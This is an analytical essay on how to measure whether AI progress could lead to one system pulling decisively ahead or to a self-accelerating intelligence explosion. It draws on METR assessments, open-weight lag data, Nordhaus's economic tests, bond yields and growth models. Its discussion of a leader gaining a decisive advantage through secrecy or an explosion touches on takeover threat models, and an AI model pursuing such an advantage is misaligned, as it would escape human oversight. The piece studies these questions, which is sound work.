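Outsiders know a little about the length of the gap. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released a version in April 2025, nearly four months later. When an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the company said it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

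METR (2026), an outside tester, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. The gap between outside testing and release was therefore at least 47 days, and longer if one counts from when Anthropic's own staff began to use the model. METR's summary for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September, only three weeks before METR recorded its observations on 5.2.

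How much a 47-day gap matters depends on whether AI research moves at the same pace inside the company as outside, which is the point in dispute. At the public pace, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.3 in 47 days, well inside METR's error bars. If research inside the company suddenly went ten times as fast, the same 47 days would bring over 15 months of progress at the public pace, and the internal horizon would be 12 times the public one. A short gap is therefore no evidence against a jump that started last month, though it is good evidence against one that happened last year.

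Testing before release only partly closes this gap. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 and concluded that the results were "consistent with" progress that was roughly on trend. It also said that the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. The results therefore couldn't rule out a jump, and METR based its conclusion partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. By September, Anthropic was sharing more. METR (2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could still review and edit the published summary, though METR signed off on the final text.

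METR's October assessment of Anthropic went further because it covered the company's research progress, not just one model. Anthropic's redactions limited what readers could see, but METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

To make Claim 4 testable again, developers could publish the scores of their strongest internal model on fixed dates, such as every three months, whether or not they planned to release it. A developer that reports only at release can choose when the public sees a jump. Each score should include the date when the model first reached it, so that readers can measure the gap instead of inferring it from the date of a test. An outside group should choose the tasks, and some must be too hard for the model, or the result will again have no upper limit.

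Companies will object that publishing scores helps their rivals. A three-month delay would meet much of this objection, and the scores would still show whether progress had been smooth, but they would come too late to warn of a jump that took six weeks. To provide that warning, an outside tester would need continuous access and permission to publish a single sentence at any time, stating whether the newest internal model is on the trend or how many months ahead of it.

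## Would the spread of capability count against one system pulling ahead?

Companies that keep internal scores secret for fear of helping rivals are assuming that knowledge about AI spreads. If it spreads fast enough, that disproves claim 5, that one developer or system will pull far ahead of all others. If AI spreads slowly from developers to the businesses that use it, that counts against the expectation that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Neither kind of spread is evidence about how capable AI can become. Ten companies could each own a superintelligence, or a superintelligence could exist for years before builders and hospitals made much use of it.

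### Hanson's case that innovations leak

In his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones. As Astral Codex Ten summarises his view, various people would improve various technologies over decades, each building on the last. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind.

Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, tests that idea on the engineer Doug Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computer tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and early forms of email and the web. If a head start on self-improving tools were enough to take over the world, Engelbart should have had a decent chance. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubts that traveling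 through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson then listed factors that decide how far the winner of a technological race finishes ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It narrows if competitors can see what the others are doing, and shared standards narrow it further by making that information easier to use. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world but Engelbart didn't.

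The historical evidence seemed to support Hanson. In *Outside View of Singularity*, an Overcoming Bias post from earlier that year, he had argued that the pioneers of each new kind of growth gained a smaller advantage over others than the pioneers of the previous one. The first form of life left no trace of any rival, but Britain, which began the Industrial Revolution, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson attributed this trend mainly to people becoming better at sharing information. An insight that can't be shared spreads only if those who have it displace those who don't. A commenter objected that outsiders can inspect a plough or a steam engine, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers.

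Yudkowsky raised another objection, arguing that AIs with different designs couldn't trade what they had learned because their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He thought it would be easier for a new AI to relearn everything from examples. Hanson answered that commercial developers try much harder than academics to make their systems compatible, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements.

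*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, gives this point to Hanson. Engineers can reuse what one neural network has learned in another, and can even merge two versions of the same image model by averaging their parameters. Several commenters disagreed, saying that developers mostly train new models from scratch and that averaging works only for models with a common origin. Yudkowsky seems closer to right about separately trained language models, but innovations can spread without AI systems directly sharing what they have learned. Engineers change jobs, researchers publish papers, and companies can train their models on the answers of a rival's model. One commenter noted that hobbyists were already doing this with GPT-4. Hanson's larger argument therefore survives, and the way to test it is to measure how long rivals take to catch up.

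### How far behind are the followers?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. The best open-weight model's lag behind the best closed one is an upper limit on the leader's public lead, because the leader's nearest rival is at least that close.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the same index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

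| Open-weight model | Year | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 175 days |

These figures understate how far behind the open models are, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Ergo led only among American open-weight models.

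Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. To test this, it recalculated both models' scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months by this lenient standard, and six months if the open model's score must be strictly higher.

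Studies disagree about whether the lag has widened or narrowed since 2024, and their results show large swings but no clear trend. Epoch AI's figure has risen slightly from its earlier average of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked near ten months in December 2024 and had shrunk to between two and three and a half by mid-2026, but *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, a month after that peak. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so a single release can turn a record gap into a small one. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that another release, in July 2026, cut the lag from the six to nine months people had cited to perhaps three to five.

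The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them more heavily to the public tests. Open models also trail further in some skills. Britain's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. The later cyber measurements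 overlap only the lower end of his range, though they compare open models with closed ones, not China with America.

Lags of a few months are strong evidence against the version of claim 5 that Hanson attacked in 2008, in which a small project overtakes the world before anyone notices. He estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%. In 2026, large companies build the leading models, and rivals match their published abilities within months, even though the code stays on the leaders' servers.

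In a second version of the argument, the leader will pull away only when AI does most of the research. Lags from years when people did that work are weak evidence about this, but 2026 offers a partial test. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025, mostly because of AI. If the benefits had stayed inside the company, rivals should have fallen further behind during 2026. Instead, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days to 64, and the model it matched in November was one of Anthropic's. This is modest evidence that innovations still leak when AI helps produce them. It comes from one follower and a small acceleration, and it leaves out models that Anthropic has not released.

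### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

If progress is speeding up, a constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the time horizon of closed models (the length of the tasks they can handle) doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore four-fifths of a doubling, which means the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long. If the doubling time shortens while the lag stays at 4.4 months, that ratio grows.

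| Time the frontier takes to double | Leader's time horizon, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 |
| 4.3 months | 2.0 |
| 2 months | 4.6 |
| 1 month | 21 |

If the length of task that AI systems can manage doubled every month, a follower 4.4 months behind would struggle with tasks longer than nine days when the leader could manage one of half a year. Anyone who cites a steady lag as evidence against claim 5 should therefore check that the ratio between the two systems' task lengths is steady too.

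Whether the leader's advantage would grow depends on why followers lag. Some of the delay comes from steps that AI can't easily speed up, such as buying chips and waiting for a training run. If these cause most of the delay, the lag will stay about the same in months, and the leader will pull away as progress accelerates. The rest of the delay comes from research, which followers can also speed up with AI. A rival four months behind can do this research with a model as good as the leader's was four months ago. If research causes most of the delay, the lag in months will shrink as progress accelerates, and the ratio of the leader's capability to its rivals' may not change.

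The record so far doesn't settle which is happening. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, while the lag Epoch measures has risen from three months to four. Together, these changes would raise the leader's advantage from about 1.3 times to 1.9 times. But Mozilla estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The two conclusions conflict because small errors in a doubling time compound quickly.

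Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how much time the leader would need. Yudkowsky said his case didn't require an explosion within a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". If rivals keep matching each advance within about four months, they would stay close behind for most of a two-year explosion. To pull ahead, the leader would need either much better secrecy than AI companies have managed or a final stage so fast that a four-month lead is decisive.

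However, two companies with the same model can still differ in power. If one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies. Claim 5 could therefore come true through a concentration of computing power, even if every important idea leaked. Studies of open-weight models can't detect this because they compare what one copy can do.

### From ability to use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay that AI Futures Project answered, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations slowly change how they work. Factories had electric motors for about forty years before productivity rose much, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their buildings and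 working methods around the motors. They expect adoption of AI to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is the easiest to test because forecasting contests measure accuracy. If AI beat the best human teams by a wide margin year after year, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about a limit on ability, though they could still be right about adoption. Slow adoption would support their claim about speed but not their claim about ability.

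Some evidence from software fits their account of adoption. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the difficulties of using open models, only 17% complained that the models didn't perform well enough. More named infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Better models alone would not remove most of those obstacles.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's help to programmers reaches the public. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

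A bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes could produce this pattern. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that design, testing and approval take as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so a team can produce about 30% more releases. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and programmers may instead be writing code that nobody needs or putting more into each release.

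The study is evidence against the assumption that when AI speeds up a task, the number of finished products rises by the same proportion. It is much weaker evidence against a prediction about AI that can do the whole job, since such a system would also speed up design and testing. The weak response of downloads may be a more lasting limit, because people have only so much time to try new software, however cheaply AI can make it.

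### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of rapid transformation in the whole economy. He uses "singularity" for a point after which ever faster improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. He argues that whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour.

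Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms switch between workers and machines. If it is 1.25, a 1% fall in the price of using machines relative to workers leads firms to raise their ratio of machines to workers by 1.25%. As machines get cheaper, spending on them rises relative to wages if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, workers become the scarce input and the share of income that goes to machines falls.

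Suppose capital earns a third of all income and the effective amount of capital per worker rises a hundredfold. Capital's share of income rises to 56% if the elasticity is 1.25, but falls to 14% if it is 0.8. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus used an elasticity of 1.25, held labour constant and let technology make capital 10% more productive each year. Growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation stayed the same, because the economy depended more and more on the part that was improving.

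The model implies that certain trends should appear before a singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary, lists six of them.

| If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth should speed up. | It was slowing. |
| Capital's share of income should head towards 100%. | It was rising, but so slowly that this would take about a century. |
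| Capital goods should become cheap at an increasing rate. | Apart from computers, their prices were falling slowly. |
| The stock of capital should grow faster than output. | It was shrinking slightly relative to output. |
| Computers and software should become most of the capital stock. | Their share was rising, but this would take more than a century. |
| Wage growth should speed up. | It was slowing. |

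Only the trends in capital's share of income and in computers' share of capital were in the right direction. Futurism lists seven indicators and also counts two as met. The seventh is whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which, according to the forum summary, means not before 2100. He reached the same conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

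Someone replying to the summary agreed that the tests count against a singularity soon. On economic arguments alone, they would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, while keeping a meaningful probability that it comes much earlier. This gives the tests about the right weight. Suppose that AI produces 0.1% of economic output and that its contribution doubles every year. After five years it is only 3.2% of the original economy, which is hard to see in national statistics, but after ten it about equals the original economy. Negative results are therefore good evidence against a singularity in the next few years, but much weaker evidence against one twenty years away.

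Nordhaus's data also predate ChatGPT. The test of computers' share of capital would probably look more favourable now, since spending on computing for AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. But that share measures investment, and a mistaken boom would raise it just as much. Productivity is the better test because it rises only if the machines are useful.

### What bond prices can reveal

Instead of waiting for growth to appear, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for signs that investors expect it. They set out their argument in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, so interest rates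 should rise. A standard formula puts the two effects together:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, expected growth at 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 2.5%. If people expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. If they still expect growth of 1.5% but also a 3% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 5.5%.

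Chow, Halperin and Mazlish showed that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates. Long-term rates were low when they first wrote, so they concluded that financial markets did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, within thirty years. Anyone who disagreed would have to think the markets were badly wrong, and could profit by borrowing at those low rates.

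The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the event is supposed to be and how soon. Suppose a bond makes a single payment when it matures in *T* years. If there is a probability *p* that extinction or enormous wealth will have made money worthless to the bond's owner by then, its price today should fall by a fraction *p*, and its yearly return must rise by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

| Chance that money is worthless by the time the bond matures | Rise in yearly return, 10-year bond | Rise in yearly return, 30-year bond |
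|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Low rates are therefore hard to explain if investors are nearly certain of an upheaval within ten years. They are compatible with investors seeing a 20% chance of one within thirty years, because many other things can move long-term rates by 0.7 points. Real rates did rise after early 2023, but government borrowing and the cost of building data centres could explain that without any expectation of explosive growth.

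In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas news that transformative AI was approaching should have raised them. In a simple model, the fall means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, whether human extinction or material abundance.

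A model release moves bond prices only if it surprises investors, so yields could fall after an impressive release if investors had expected a better one. There were also few releases, and other news affects bonds in the same weeks. Both studies measure investors' beliefs about AI, which are evidence about AI itself only to the extent that investors are well informed. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad three years before it happened, and there is no obvious reason to think bond traders would have done much better.

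### A version that flat data cannot touch

Nearly all of these economic results are consistent with Yudkowsky's view. In 2021 he forecast ordinary growth until the very end, because he expected AI to do little for economic output before it could bypass the human economy. An AI that could design and build its own advanced machinery wouldn't need customers, permits or a sales force, so the obstacles that slow adoption would no longer protect anyone. Flat productivity figures are about as likely on his view as on Narayanan and Kapoor's, so they don't help decide between the two.

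He said this before the data came in, so he wasn't making an excuse for the results. But it means that Nordhaus's tests and the software study can count against only those versions of the case in which AI changes the world through ordinary businesses. One such version predicts that AI will soon double the growth rate by making firms more productive, and the tests and the study can count against it every year.

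Bond prices come closer to testing Yudkowsky's version, because interest rates should rise if investors expect extinction, even while output stays flat. Low rates therefore suggest that investors don't share his view. He could consistently reply that they are wrong and won't find out in time to trade on it.

Yudkowsky would find an economic boom harder to explain than stagnation. If world output doubled within four years while people were still running the economy, Christiano's prediction would have come true, and Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth until the end would have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have been wrong, since they expect changes of that size to take decades.

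## What measurements would show that AI is speeding up its own development?

An intelligence explosion might reach the economy late, but it would have to begin in AI research. Claim 3, that superintelligence will come through self-sustaining acceleration, therefore makes its earliest predictions about how quickly AI companies' models improve and how much of that improvement comes from AI.

### The growth equation

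Many models of self-improvement start from one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is AI's level of capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how much a more capable AI speeds up progress. It is different from the ratio of successive gains used to illustrate Good's argument, though the threshold for both is 1.

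If *r* is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, doubling the capability less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* becomes infinite within a finite time. For any *r*, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows the number of months per doubling if the first takes 12 months.

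| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 24 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6 |

Von Foerster's population curve, in which each doubling took about half as long as the last, has an *r* of about 2. The accelerating version of the *AI 2027* model, in which each doubling takes 10% less time, has an *r* of about 1.15.

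Early data can't show which case is real. The next table lists capability as a multiple of its starting level.

| Time since the start | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 years | 6.3 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 years | 16 | 32 | 183 |
| 7 years | 35 | 128 | 137,000 |

After two years, the fastest curve is only 1.2 times as high as the slowest. METR's time horizon for a single model can be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so it couldn't distinguish the two curves. After five years, the fastest is more than 11 times as high, and even a crude test would show the difference. But when *r* is 1.2, the curve reaches infinity after 7.7 years, so waiting five years for clear evidence would leave less than three years before that point.

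A second difficulty is that the equation describes AI improving itself, while real progress also depends on growing numbers of chips and people. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. People devised that technique, so someone who fitted the equation to those years might have found an *r* above 1 even though AI had contributed little. To test claim 3, we need to know how fast AI would have progressed if the numbers of chips and staff had stayed constant.

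### The time each round takes

The equation also implies that any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite on a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this comes from the form of the equation and isn't true in general. For example, if the speed of progress is proportional to *A* multiplied by its logarithm, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows.

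Few formulas fall into that gap, and Ord's more important argument is about time. AI improves in rounds rather than continuously. A model helps people design its successor, engineers train it, and only then can the successor help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any year, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date.

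Capability can become infinite in a finite period only if the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI systems had taken over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. With rounds that shorten like this, capability could become infinite even if each round added only a fixed amount.

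Growth could still be extreme if the generation time were fixed. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. Capability would be about a thousand times its original level after one year and 69 billion times after two, but it would never become infinite. Claim 3 requires only that progress keep accelerating, so this growth would satisfy it.

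Ord thinks a different course is plausible, in which each round multiplies capability by roughly the same factor. Progress would then accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. For example, if each round doubles capability and its length falls from twelve months to three, yearly growth rises from twofold to sixteenfold and stays there. AI might pass the best humans before or after the acceleration ends.

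Companies could measure generation time, and Ord suggests that governments might require them to report it for each main stage of training. Doubling time can't replace it, because it combines the length of a round with the size of the gain. If the largest training runs still take about three months several years from now, most versions of claim 3 will have to rely on ever larger gains per round, or on improvements that don't need a new training run.

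Ord also warns against reading too much into measurements from a short period, because whether growth leads to infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and speed. A slow stretch now could precede a much faster one. He considers an *r* above 1 over some range evidence for an explosion, and an *r* below 1 evidence against it, but neither is proof. If monthly growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, the curve would stay finite on every date, though many people would see those first three months as the start of a curve towards infinity.

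The value of *r* also depends on the scale. If capability doubles every year on one scale, *r* is 1. The logarithm of that scale rises by the same amount each year, so *r* is 0 for the same AI on the logarithmic scale. A measure can also become infinite without implying unlimited intelligence. METR's time horizon could become infinite if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or couldn't learn from a few examples. The infinite horizon that Lifland used to defend *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve would therefore not by itself show that superintelligence had arrived.

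### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Staff numbers and computing power are easier to work with than "capability" because they have natural units. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses them to estimate whether software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion while the chip supply and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

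The usual equations treat research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much useful work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Getting better at a task that AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

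An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that need people still limit progress, which is the bottleneck Thorstad describes. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to do all of it. The company gains no extra AI researchers, and progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

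Each condition compares progress with the research that produced it. Every time total research effort doubles, efficiency must more than double. The limit that human-only tasks place on research, which is the most research the company could do with unlimited AI labour, must also more than double. Tadepalli calls the two ratios "returns", and both must be above 1.

He estimates the returns on efficiency from a weighted average of four published figures. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After a correction for cheaper hardware, that figure implies that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives returns of 1.07, so each doubling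 of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

The result depends heavily on which source is used. The science-test figure alone would give returns of 1.36. Another of the four sources counts only innovations that help models of every size equally, and finds that these improved efficiency 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. That figure alone would give returns of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

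Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon. He uses a doubling time of 131 days and attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the distribution of work between short and long tasks in METR's test that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives returns of 3.45. The distribution is a weak point because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours would have given returns of about 1.4.

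Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs, drawn at random from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| Condition | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval | Simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both (an explosion) | – | – | 49% |

In 37% of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Only capability fell short in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and the data behind them are too poor for a precise probability, so he says it is not the probability of an explosion.

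His most useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress is the best thing to measure next. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations from the slowest fifth for efficiency and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth. Someone who accepts the model would therefore have to stop expecting a software intelligence explosion if better data showed that efficiency less than doubles each time research doubles.

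### Why his returns are not the first equation's *r*

It would be easy to put Tadepalli's 3.45 or 1.07 into the growth equation, but they measure something else. In the long run, the two are related by

*r* = 1 + *β*(*r** − 1)

where *r** is the lower of his two returns and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both *r* and *r** have their dividing line at 1, but they can be far apart elsewhere.

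If *β* is 0.5, an invented value, the central estimate of 1.07 gives an *r* of 1.035. After a first doubling of 12 months, the next three would take 11.7, 11.4 and 11.2 months. No existing test of AI could distinguish that from steady growth, so an explosion at Tadepalli's central estimate could be under way for years before anyone could confirm it. At the top of his range for efficiency, 2.52, *r* would be 1.76, and the same three doublings would take 7.1, 4.2 and 2.5 months. Observers would notice that acceleration within two years. Measuring the returns directly is therefore most valuable when they are close to 1.

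### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model assumes that all computing power goes to running AI researchers and none to training new models or running experiments, although Davidson considers a shortage of chips for experiments the most plausible bottleneck. Tadepalli says his paper is about what AI labour can contribute, not everything an explosion would need. He cites a way to count experiments as part of the research effort. Counting them makes total effort grow faster, at about 3.2-fold a year, and would lower the central estimate of returns on efficiency from 1.07 to 0.80, so the central case would no longer be an explosion.

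Other omissions could lead the model to understate the chance of an explosion. The model always leaves some tasks that only people can do, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also treats an AI that is better than any human at choosing experiments as merely a more efficient worker, although many forecasts of a rapid explosion depend on AI having that skill.

The data also cover different periods. Staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, while figures for the cost of running models cover April 2024 to November 2025. People did nearly all the research during those years, so the number of staff was a reasonable measure of effort, but it is becoming less reliable. If AI does a quarter of a company's research, counting only employees understates the effort and makes the returns look too high. Future estimates will need a way to count AI labour too.

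### What AI companies report

Google DeepMind published the clearest negative finding. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

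Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, gave a different impression a month later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because AI could be a major factor in progress that isn't accelerating if it does work that the company would otherwise have needed many more people to do. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on an index that the company tracked over time, while the interview gives no comparable figure.

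At Anthropic, by contrast, METR's assessment found a marked speed-up, and AI completes a growing share of the company's research with little supervision. Anthropic also has the best inventory of such work so far. Tadepalli reports that the inventory divides model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time it takes and rates how far AI has automated it. He could not use the inventory to estimate capability because Anthropic published only the totals.

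Some outsiders suspected an acceleration at Anthropic even before METR's assessment. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier trend on a combined index of benchmarks, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. One model's score wasn't enough to settle this. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, also scored above trend, and its developer had an explanation that didn't involve self-improvement.

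OpenAI has released a record of its models' loss, which measures their error in predicting text, before they go through later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that across 13 models since GPT-3.5, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

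The change is striking, and it appears in a measure that nobody designed to make AI agents look good. But loss also falls when a company uses more chips or better training data, so the curve alone doesn't show how much of the change came from methods that AI helped find. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so training on more code might improve this result more than it improves the model in general.

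These companies report an index, a share of work and a loss curve, and nobody can convert one into another. Even a direct estimate of how much AI speeds up research would not settle claim 3. If AI makes a company's research twice as fast and that factor stays at two, capability that used to double every 12 months will double every 6, with no further acceleration. Claim 3 requires the factor to keep rising as models improve, and establishing that takes several measurements at different times.

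AI Futures Project's November 2026 update relies on an estimate of research speedup at one company, and that estimate has the same limit. DeepMind's finding is also a reason to be careful about applying one company's figure to the whole industry.

Experiments could reduce the guesswork. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one so that they couldn't give it only the tasks that suited it. This method is getting harder to use. When METR repeated the study with 57 programmers later that year, it warned that they had been selective about which tasks they submitted and that their reported times were unreliable. Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only how quickly people finish tasks, which can improve without speeding up a company's discoveries.

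### What would change researchers' minds

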